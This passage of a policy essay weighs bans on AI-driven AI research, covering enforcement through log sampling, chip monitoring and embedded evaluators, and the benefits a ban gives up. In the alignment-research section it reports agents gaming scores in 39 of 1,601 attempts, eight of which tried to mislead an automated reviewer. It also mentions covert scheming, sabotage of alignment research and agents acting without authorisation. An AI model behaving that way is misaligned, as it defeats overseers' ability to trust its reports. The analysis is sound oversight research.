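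Companies have both loosened and tightened their limits, so the direction of the changes doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic gave up its pause pledge and later adopted a wait. OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that a training run will be safe, before major reinforcement learning runs, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Altman said there that the older policies had focused more on releasing finished models than on developing them. In a June post, he and Pachocki retreated from the goal of a fully autonomous AI researcher by 2028 and wrote instead of AI working "in tandem" with people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. The post still listed an automated AI researcher among the company's goals.

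The record better supports a more modest conclusion: whatever their motives, the companies could change every one of these limits on their own, and they changed several within three years. A law would at least make such changes harder. But this is an argument for binding limits in general, and it supports a compulsory wait as much as a ban.

### Moving the decision to someone else

Most of the proposed bans have an approval clause, so they would move the judgement to another body. That body would have no shareholders but would still face pressure, as NASA's managers did from a launch schedule. The Federal Aviation Administration, which Amodei used as his model in June, let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

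An AI agency would now answer to Trump, who dismissed Amodei's September appeal by saying "whoever wins AI, wins". Some of the agency's staff would also hope to work for the companies later. But regulators can also have reason to refuse too often. Drug officials expect public blame if they approve a harmful drug, and mostly don't if they delay a useful one. Supporters of a ban might welcome this caution, though people who expect AI to cure diseases would not.

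Amodei's waiting period handles this better than an ordinary approval clause because the agency could only extend it. An official under pressure from a company or a president could decline to add time but couldn't let anyone start early. A ban could do the same by setting a minimum period during which nobody may approve anything. For pauses, lawmakers could require a company to publish its conditions for resuming before it starts working to meet them, and require someone outside the company to confirm that it has met them. None of the companies that paused in 2026 had to do either.

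## What inspectors could detect

Moving a decision from a company to a government helps only if the government can find out what the company does afterwards. Supporters of a flat ban argue that breaches of it are easier to detect than breaches of a partial limit. A single instance proves that a company has broken a ban, whereas an inspector enforcing a partial limit has to measure how much the company did, and the company can dispute the measurement. Easier detection would also make cheating easier to deter.

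### What leaves a trace

Building a successor takes chips, electricity, software and people, and inspectors can look for evidence of each.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Who is able to train a large model | Chips sold before tracking began; what owners do with them |
| Power use | Large data centres at work | Clusters of a few hundred chips |
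| Records of training runs | The size, date and method of each run | Whether a person or a model designed it |
| Logs of agent activity | Which model did what, and who approved it | Anything done outside the logged systems |
| Staff testimony | Secret projects and the reasons for decisions | Projects that few people know about |

Electricity use is a weak clue to smaller training runs. The largest run that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow, 10^24 operations, takes about 250 of Nvidia's H100 chips three months at half their theoretical speed. At 2025 prices the chips would cost about $8 million. With cooling they would draw roughly 350 kilowatts, about as much as a large supermarket, which would not stand out on an electricity bill. Frontier training is much harder to hide because it takes thousands of chips.

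Small experiments need even less equipment, and some breaches leave almost no physical evidence. If a researcher asks a model how to improve a training method and types in the change herself, the code records will attribute the change to her. Only a log of the conversation, if the company kept one, would show that the idea came from the model.

The breaches that are hardest to detect are mostly not the most dangerous. If a researcher has to read an AI's idea and decide to use it, the work goes no faster than she can. A process that moved too fast for people to follow would probably need thousands of agents running day and night, which takes chips and produces logs. The exception is a single very good idea, such as the transformer, which could be dangerous and still hard to detect because it fits in a short paper.

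Inspectors could also learn about secret projects from people who know of them. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they would forbid, few enough for governments to rely on interviews and whistleblower programmes. If 50 people know about a breach and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 92%, compared with 23% if only five people know. Automating AI research makes such small groups more likely, because agents do work that would otherwise have needed staff, so this source of evidence gets weaker as the danger grows.

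Employees can report events more reliably than they can estimate the size of an effect. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a report on the risks of automated research, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR objected to the sample size, the granularity of the questions and their framing, and its earlier research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. An engineer may not know whether AI makes her twice as fast, but she can say whether a model launched last Tuesday's training run without permission. Employees' reports would therefore be more useful for enforcing a ban than for enforcing a percentage limit.

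### Reading a sample of the logs

Suppose a company logs every session in which an agent does research, and an inspector reads a random sample. If a share b of all sessions breaks the ban, the chance that a sample of n sessions contains at least one breach is

1 − (1 − b)^n.

With b at 1% and n at 300, the chance is 95%.

Now suppose the law instead lets AI lead up to 20% of the sessions, and the true share is 26%, the figure Anthropic reported for its research in August. A sample of 300 would contain about 78 AI-led sessions, where a company exactly at the cap would average 60. The inspector has to allow for luck. If she accepts a 5% risk of wrongly accusing a company at the cap, and wants an 80% chance of catching this one, she needs

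n = [(1.645 × √(0.20 × 0.80) + 0.842 × √(0.26 × 0.74)) / 0.06]²,

or about 293 sessions. (The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.)

The two samples are almost the same size, but the comparison slightly favors the cap because it gives the inspector only an 80% chance of success. For a 95% chance in both cases, she would have to read about 530 sessions under the cap. Even then, the ban saves her less than half of the reading, and small breaches take many sessions to detect under either law. Checking a ban that 0.1% of sessions break takes about 3,000 sessions, and telling 22% from a 20% cap takes about 2,500, with an 80% chance of success.

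Sampling is also much better at detecting repeated violations than single ones. The breach that supporters of a ban fear most may be one session in which an agent launches a successor. If the company logs a million sessions, the inspector would have to read 950,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding that one. She would do better to start from the large training runs. If five developers each start four a year, she can examine all 20.

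The main advantage of a ban over a cap is that nobody has to agree on how to measure AI's share of the work. Suppose a team finishes 1,000 tasks in a month. AI leads 600 that take ten minutes each, and people lead 400 that take three hours each. AI has then led 60% of the tasks but only about 8% of the hours. The team is far over a 20% cap if the share is measured in tasks, and well under it if the share is measured in hours. Inspectors couldn't resolve this by reading more logs.

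Anthropic and METR have already had a disagreement of this kind, over the acceleration threshold in Anthropic's scaling policy. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez) describes the threshold as the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August, the company said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the company was less certain in the private version of the report, where it gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two "plausible". METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

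METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR had seen the private report and much other internal data, so a lack of access didn't cause the disagreement. If a legal duty had depended on the difference between 1.97 and 2, Anthropic could have disputed it for months.

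### When ordinary work uses AI everywhere

The sampling example assumes the inspector recognises a breach when she reads one. That was easy to assume when few researchers used AI, but by August AI was involved in over 90% of Anthropic's research and development.

If sessions follow the same pattern, about 270 of the 300 in the sample involve AI in some way. Under ControlAI's condition, the inspector has to decide whether the AI had a "major role" in each one, which is unclear for activities such as tuning training settings overnight. If she wrongly judges 2% of the innocent sessions to be breaches, she will report about six false breaches alongside about three real ones. The company will contest all nine, and a court will have to decide which uses count. The parties will then have much the same argument over each session as they would have had over how to measure a share.

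A literal ban on any AI help would avoid this, since every use would be a breach. But inspectors would then find breaches everywhere and have to choose whom to prosecute, which would bring back the discretion the ban was meant to remove.

Under a ban on fully autonomous self-improvement, few sessions would be possible violations, but the inspector would have to judge how much thought a person had given to an approval. The log can show that a manager approved a 40-page plan 20 seconds after receiving it, which is good evidence that she didn't read it. If she waited two hours, the inspector can't tell whether she read it.

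Breaches are easiest to spot when the law forbids a definite act that appears directly in the records, such as starting a training run above a certain size without an outside approver's signature. Breaches of a compulsory waiting period are also easy to spot. If a new model may not do research for its first 90 days, a single research session on day 60 proves a breach, as it would under a ban. So the claim that a ban makes breaches easier to detect holds against percentage caps, but not against every partial limit. If the rule exempted safety work, though, inspectors would again have to judge what each session was for.

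Outside evaluators already lack definite claims to check. According to Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, companies don't usually make structured, standardised statements about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. She worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature while the science of losing control of AI is so young. A well-drafted ban or waiting period would at least give evaluators something definite to check, though it wouldn't tell them whether a company that complied was safe.

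### Watching the chips

An inspector who can't trust a company's logs can look at its hardware. Scher and colleagues propose that governments find existing AI chips, track new ones and check what their owners do with them. To find existing chips, intelligence and police agencies would combine supply-chain records, compulsory reports, power data, whistleblowers' tips and inspections on demand. New chips are easier to track because so few companies make them. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary registration because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

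Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to the monitored facilities. They would first determine whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. Tamper-resistant mechanisms built into the chips might later do some of this monitoring and allow fewer inspections. This technology is at an early stage, though, and Scher and colleagues don't expect it to be reliable on chips in unknown locations.

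*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how inspectors might check a large training run while the developer kept its models and data confidential. The chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory. The developer would keep a record of the run, and inspectors would test whether the record accounted for the snapshots.

A large run uses so many chips that inspectors can detect it by checking very few. If a forbidden run used 5% of a country's million chips, and the snapshot on any one of those chips would expose it, a random check of 60 chips would have a 95% chance of detecting the run. If the run used only 16 chips, inspectors would have to check about 170,000 for the same chance.

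*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches to verification, so that one can fail without the others failing too. They include security features in chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and whistleblower programmes. The study is about activities that use thousands of high-end chips. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) calls for standard accounts of the computation companies use to train and run models, and hard caps on both uses. Security features in the chips, like those in modern phones, would help to enforce the caps.

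None of these methods can show who designed a training run. Chip data from a run of 10^25 operations may look the same whether a person or a model planned it. Inspectors could therefore use chip monitoring to check compliance with the draft treaty's limits or the Sanders-Casar pause, both of which restrict training itself. Monitoring would be much less useful for Bengio's proposal or the Beijing red line, where the legality of a run depends on what people contributed.

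Monitoring the chips that run existing models wouldn't be enough to detect AI research, because an agent doing that research and an agent writing software for a bank can place similar demands on a chip. Inspectors would have to read the agents' work.

Violations also have to be detected early enough to act on. Because the draft treaty lets existing chips remain in use, a country that openly abandoned it might be able to build superintelligence before others could respond. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could extend the time needed to build it to a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose to allow the chips so that people could keep using current AI, and are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the agreement would be enough.

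### Research on modest hardware

Even perfect monitoring of data centres would miss research on a handful of chips, and that research can reduce the number of chips that a dangerous model needs. Scher and colleagues take this objection seriously. If the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, the minimum size of cluster that inspectors must monitor has to fall just as fast. A limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

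A cluster small enough to escape registration can already do useful work. In about five months, 16 H100s could do all the further training that the draft treaty permits on an older model. The experiment in which a mid-sized open model edited its own weights presumably used far less compute than a frontier training run, and data-centre monitoring would probably have missed it.

The draft treaty forbids research on better algorithms for this reason. The most reliable part of the system therefore depends on the ban that is hardest to verify, since verification relies on interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues offer one indirect check. A medium-sized training run that used a method not on the approved list would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

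The objection may also overstate what a small secret laboratory could achieve. Most algorithmic progress seems to have helped large models more than small ones. A group with 16 chips might therefore discover a valuable technique but still need thousands of chips to benefit from it, which would make the group detectable again. This reply fails if the discovery is part of a different approach to AI that needs little computation, or if it makes existing models much more capable.

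The objection therefore matters more the longer the ban is meant to last. At the past rate of progress, the necessary computation would fall by a factor of nine over a two-year pause, which a legislature could offset by lowering its thresholds. Over the 20 years of ControlAI's plan, it would fall by a factor of about 3.5 billion. Progress would surely slow long before then if nobody could test ideas on large models, so this figure isn't a forecast. But a ban lasting decades would need good control of research, and nobody has shown that inspectors could provide it.

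### Evaluators inside the companies

A person working inside the company with access to its systems can see some of what chip monitoring misses. METR's study of Anthropic is the best example so far. METR's staff saw internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also learned about three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training had finished between July and October. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, says the acceleration is visible only when these internal models are counted. An observer who tested only public products could have missed it.

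The study was small, however. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to study a company that runs tens of thousands of agents at once. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. METR's access had some limits, but Rodriguez reports that METR found the company shared much more than expected.

METR could publish much less than it could see. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, though METR could disclose that the company had used this right and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR also acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so having access to it was not enough to be certain.

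Redactions of this kind would matter less under a national ban, because an agency could read the evidence in private and act on it. They would be a serious obstacle to a treaty, because neither China nor the United States would have reason to accept the word of the other's evaluators that hidden evidence showed compliance.

According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has said that this study was separate from the embedded evaluators, the outside assessors the company promised in September to admit. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), posted on October 15, announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk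 assessment teams, and that the company can't veto their findings. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly challenge without revealing the redacted content.

Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. The lack of access to architecture, the basic design of a model, is a significant gap for anyone enforcing a ban on self-improvement, because a new architecture is among the most important things an AI researcher could contribute. An evaluator who can't see a successor's design can still read the logs of the agents that worked on it, but will find it harder to tell how much of the design they changed.

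Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest, where evaluators investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had become more open.

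OpenAI signed agreements on November 16 with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI says they may receive models at different stages of training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk with the researchers responsible, depending on what each assessment needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that these terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised in September.

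Six people from Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months, assessing four claims about whether models might covertly work against their developers: that training didn't encourage such behaviour, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. These claims matter to anyone relying on an agent's reports, but none of them addresses whether an AI system designed its successor, so a company could satisfy all four and still breach a ban on self-improvement.

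The terms also weaken staff testimony, which is often the only evidence of an idea's origin. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. Such interviews would help, but an employee who reveals a breach would also want legal protection for her job, which no evaluator can grant.

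All of these evaluators work at the invitation of the companies they evaluate. An inspector enforcing a ban would need a legal right to enter, to take her own sample of the logs and to interview staff without a manager present. She would still depend partly on what the company had noticed, and developers have sometimes learned of their agents' unauthorised acts only days or weeks later. If a successor system took only a week to train, an inspector who relied on the company's records might not learn of the breach until the successor was already running.

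## What experiments show about the benefits a ban gives up

Even a perfectly enforced ban would give up some benefits. In the comparison between acting early and waiting, C stood for this total loss, which has three parts. AI would improve more slowly, so the medicines and other goods that better AI might bring would come later. Alignment researchers would lose the help of AI systems. And AI companies would have to pay people to do routine engineering that agents now do.

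The loss of engineering productivity is the easiest to estimate in dollars and probably the smallest. Most of the proposed bans would let a bank's programmers keep using their coding assistants, so the cost would fall mainly on AI developers. Suppose AI makes each engineer 1.3 times as productive. Without it, a company with 1,000 engineers would need 300 more to do the same work, at a cost of $150 million a year if each costs $500,000. If AI makes each engineer twice as productive, the company would need 1,000 more, at $500 million a year. Anthropic could afford either amount, if it could hire enough engineers.

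### How much faster AI makes engineers

The most careful measurement of how AI affects developers' speed dates from spring 2025 and is now out of date. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. According to Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*, the tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them 20% faster. This suggests that a ban would have saved them time.

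Because tasks were assigned at random, the developers couldn't have skewed the comparison by saving AI for the hardest ones. But the trial tested early-2025 tools on people who knew their code very well, so it is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The gap between what the developers believed and what METR measured will probably matter for longer, since most later figures are self-reported.

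In one such survey, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had raised the value of their work. Their answers averaged about 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, though METR gave reasons to doubt the size of the effect. The survey asked separately about speed, which can rise more than value. For example, an engineer who has an agent draw ten charts that she would otherwise have skipped makes charts much faster, but may gain very little from them.

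To avoid relying on self-reports, METR researcher Thomas Kwa started from the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's staff merge. Kwa (2026) concluded that, under standard economic models, coding agents alone must have more than doubled what a researcher there achieves. As a rough illustration, suppose research output depends equally on code and on everything else, so that it grows with the square root of the amount of code. Eight times as much code then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. If half of the new code is padding, output only doubles. The weak point of Kwa's estimate is the assumption that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

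### Research with a score and research without one

Slower progress in AI itself is a larger loss, and experiments on it have given mixed results. In Anthropic's training-code task, a model has to speed up a program that trains a small language model. The best Claude model made the program about three times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast by April 2026. Anthropic has estimated that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up, and Noahpinion notes that the models now do significantly better than people given the same amount of time.

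The 52-fold speed-up applies to the program, not to research as a whole. Companies have also spent years optimising their real training code, which leaves less to gain. By Amdahl's law, if optimising code takes up a tenth of a team's time, doing it instantly makes the team only 1.11 times as fast. The task does show that models are very good at improving something when a computer can immediately check whether a change has worked.

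Open-ended research lacks that kind of feedback. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering and wrote their own papers, but the original researchers reviewed these and rejected both. A repeat of one case with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar result.

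Two cases are too few to give a success rate, and people who have already answered a question may prefer their own approach. But they are also best placed to spot a weak argument, which a benchmark can't do. Taking the two experiments together, I think AI in mid-2026 could do most of the labour of a research project but was much less reliable at deciding what the results meant.

### From a speed-up to a loss

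If AI makes research u times as fast, a year of work with AI achieves as much as u years without it. A ban on all AI help therefore gives up 1 − 1/u of each year's progress. That is 23% when u is 1.3 and 50% when u is 2.

| u | Basis for the figure | Share of yearly progress lost | Delay to a result that is one year away with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Low end of METR's range for Anthropic | 23% | 4 months |
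| 1.9 | METR's central estimate | 47% | 11 months |
| 3 | High end of METR's range | 67% | 2 years |
| 12 | Informal staff polls at Anthropic | 92% | 11 years |

Infobae reports that the range from 1.3 to 3 is METR's own judgement of where the true figure might lie. The central estimate must be adjusted because a ban would remove only AI's part of the acceleration. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, Anthropic would slow from 1.9 times its old pace to 1.18 times, a loss of 38%.

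Even that 80% is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. A ban on AI help wouldn't undo that kind of advance. However, OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, so much of the effect should already be in METR's baseline period.

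The loss also depends on the terms of the ban. ControlAI's condition, read strictly, would give up nearly all of AI's contribution, while Bengio's would at present give up almost none of it.

A higher u increases both the progress a ban gives up and the danger. When u is 1.1, a broad ban gives up 9% of yearly progress, and there is little sign of a runaway process. When u is 10, the ban gives up 90%, and each generation of AI is helping to build the next at ten times the pace people could manage alone. A ban therefore gives up the least when the danger looks smallest. This strengthens the case for acting early, because companies and their customers will resist more once they have more to lose. But today's u understates how much progress a lasting ban would give up, since u would probably have kept rising without one.

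### What a year of delay is worth

Published estimates of the cost of delay differ enormously, and a few assumptions account for most of the difference. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones imagines that AI makes living standards grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of human extinction in every year of use. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

g > r × v,

where g is the growth rate, r is the yearly risk, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones starts with v at 6. Since 1% × 6 is less than 10%, society should begin.

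As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from another purchase. They should stop when v reaches 10. In Jones's first case, v rises by 1 each time consumption grows 2.7-fold, so they stop after 40 years. Those 40 years make them 55 times as rich if they survive, but carry a one-in-three risk of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value somewhat faster, they stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run about a 4% risk of extinction. At a yearly risk of 2%, they should never start.

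So the answer depends heavily on how much people value becoming very rich, which no AI experiment can settle. Jones also finds that people should accept far more risk if AI makes them live longer, because forgoing AI would then also mean earlier deaths.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has published arguments on both sides. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he counted everyone who might ever live, including in other galaxies. On that view, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he counted only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds, they might live for 1,400 years. Building it would then give them a higher life expectancy than never building it, unless the chance of disaster exceeded 97% (1 − 40/1,400).

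Hardly any supporter of a ban wants to wait forever, though, and the calculation is very different for a delay. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If a successful superintelligence would immediately prevent all of those deaths, which is about the most generous assumption possible, a year's delay is worthwhile for people alive today if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If superintelligence is two years away and u is 1.9, a ban on AI help delays it by 1.8 years and has to lower the risk by about 1.4 points. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could easily believe a ban would do that, but a risk of 1% is too small to fall by 1.4 points.

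In 2026, Bostrom's advice for many of the cases he modelled was to move quickly until the system is nearly ready, then pause briefly before using it fully. A pause at that stage lets researchers study the system itself. It also requires that people can still stop at that stage, which supporters of an early ban doubt.

### What narrow tools could still deliver

A ban gives up less if other kinds of AI can provide the same benefits, as Aguirre argues they can. He would avoid systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, and would instead build "Tool AI" that lacks at least one of the three. He expects such tools to transform medicine and speed up science while people stay in control.

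AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the best example. It does one thing, biologists worldwide use it, and two of its creators shared a Nobel Prize for it. DeepMind trained the 2021 version on 128 processor cores in about 11 days. Even at full theoretical speed, those cores would have performed fewer than 10^22 operations in that time, so the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would not have regulated the training run.

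ControlAI's condition might not have allowed the way DeepMind trained AlphaFold. DeepMind had a trained version predict the shapes of about 350,000 proteins, then used those predictions as much of the training data for a better version, which it trained from scratch. This posed no threat to human control, and a ban meant to preserve narrow tools should say explicitly that they may improve one another.

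Existing general systems would also become more useful even if no successors were built. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Their examples of expensive tasks include searching for new uses for existing drugs, so some of the medical benefit would arrive even if AI stopped getting more capable.

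But much of that fall in cost comes from better algorithms. Hardware improves about 1.5-fold a year, and with that improvement alone, the $1 billion task would still cost $88 million after six years. A law that halted research on efficiency would lose most of this benefit, while a law that only kept AI systems out of that research would make the benefit arrive more slowly.

Narrow tools probably can't provide every benefit of advanced AI. Amodei, a biologist by training, says he went into AI because he thought it would become the most effective way to speed up the search for treatments. Developing a drug takes many kinds of work, from choosing a target to designing a trial, and a system that could do all of it would be fairly general. Faster research wouldn't shorten every step, though, because patients would still have to take the drug for months or years before anyone knew whether it was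 safe. Amodei also expects advanced AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse.

### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

AI's help with alignment research would be a more awkward benefit to give up, because losing it could undermine the purpose of the ban. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the field has far more promising ideas than people to test them. They had AI agents work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents outperformed human researchers.

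*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment so far. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train ten unwanted behaviours out of small open models. The paper came out of an Anthropic fellowship programme and first appeared under a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

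| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Under pressure, states what it has internally represented as false |
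| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source in front of it doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, saw the score and tried again. A method was scored by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed, so raising a model from 60% to 90% closed three-quarters of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives more weight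 to poor results than an ordinary average does. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap would score 40% instead of 57%.

According to Anthropic's summary, the agents found methods that closed between 26% and 96% of the gap for each of the ten failures. The methods also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 people to propose methods. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas, which covered seven of the failures, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

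Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, because each person submitted a proposal without being able to test and improve it, while the agents scored about 150 methods and kept the best. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. A researcher would normally have noticed this after one trial run and tried to fix it. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also overstates the agents' result. If every method actually closed 50% of the gap and the scores had a standard deviation of 5 points, the best would appear to close about 63%.

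In the widely quoted result on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people closed 20%, but the 20% is an average over six people's proposals. Anthropic also says that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human one, which implies that the best person closed between 60% and 70% of the gap.

A fairer test would give people the same 48 hours and the same chip. Even so, the experiment shows that agents can do this work cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a researcher. The agents also relied heavily on earlier human work. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one published technique, and in a single trial without the literature review, they closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%.

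The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often they resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, but in eight cases they tried to mislead the automated reviewer about what they were doing. None of these attempts produced a method that the study reported. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

Another trial was closer to what a ban would forbid. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to correct an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It closed 65% of the gap, while the version Anthropic released after full alignment training closed 72%. But Sonnet 5 was working directly on the audit that produced the score, and Anthropic's ordinary training has to address far more than ten failures.

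### Whether a ban helps or hurts alignment research

If AI speeds up both alignment research and the development of dangerous systems, a ban slows both. Whether the ban helps depends on how much alignment research people finish before dangerous systems arrive. Suppose people working without AI would build dangerous systems in four years, and AI makes capability research twice as fast. Let s be the factor by which AI speeds up alignment research.

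| Policy | Years until the danger | Alignment work done by then if s = 1.5 | If s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 2 | 3 years' worth | 6 years' worth |
| Ban on all AI help | 4 | 4 years' worth | 4 years' worth |
| Ban that exempts alignment research | 4 | 6 years' worth | 12 years' worth |

A ban on all AI help hurts alignment only if s is larger than u. The experiments suggest that s is very large for failures that a benchmark can measure, but it may be close to 1 for the rest. If agents speed up the measurable work tenfold and leave the rest unchanged, s exceeds 2 only when the measurable work makes up more than about 56% of alignment research.

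Chen and colleagues fear that s will fall behind, with alignment improving more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to test. More dangerous failures may show up only when a model works on its own for days, and each test would then take days too.

### Exempting safety research

The table's last row, which favors an exemption, assumes that the exemption lets through only alignment research. If work done under the exemption also makes capability research 1.5 times as fast, the danger arrives after 2.7 years instead of 4. With s at 1.5, the exemption then yields 4 years' worth of alignment research, the same as a complete ban.

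Safety research has improved AI capabilities before. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems from people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better, partly as a contribution to safety. OpenAI later applied it to language models. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than 100 times its size, and the technique helped make ChatGPT a success. The 2017 paper was both safety and capability research, so no official reading it could have assigned it to only one category.

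The agents in the August study present the same difficulty, because their code is public and someone who replaced the deception benchmarks with programming tests would have a system for automating capability research. Several of the ten repairs would also make a model a better research assistant, most obviously those for hallucination and concealed uncertainty.

An exemption could still restrict how the work is done, which is easier to check than its purpose. Chen and colleagues already imposed some suitable conditions. Each agent had to describe its method before it saw any result, a monitor compared the description with the code, and every run had the same small computing budget. They also disqualified methods that made a model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. A regulator would also want to examine methods that significantly improved any of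 these abilities.

A different objection is that the exempted research might be wrong. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe three ways automated alignment research could fail. The AI might sabotage the research. The research might find no solution, but people would at least know that. Or it might produce a convincing solution with errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, even if no system meant any harm. They think this last failure is a serious danger because much alignment research consists of tasks that people find hard to judge.

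Such errors would be particularly damaging under a ban that ends when scientists judge it safe to go on. Khanna's proposal and the draft treaty both depend on such a judgement. If AI systems had done most of the research behind it, a mistake could lead to the ban being lifted before it is safe.

A cautious exemption might therefore let agents work on failures that a public test can measure, but only in models no more capable than those already released, and require people to decide whether to apply the results to a new model. This would still allow most of what the August study achieved, but not a model's work on its own stronger successor, which companies would probably miss most.

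## What researchers and the public say

Supporters of a ban say that many AI researchers share their fears and that most of the public would back it. Researchers' views are evidence about the danger, since they know how AI research is done. Public opinion matters because a ban has to pass a legislature and then stay in force.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

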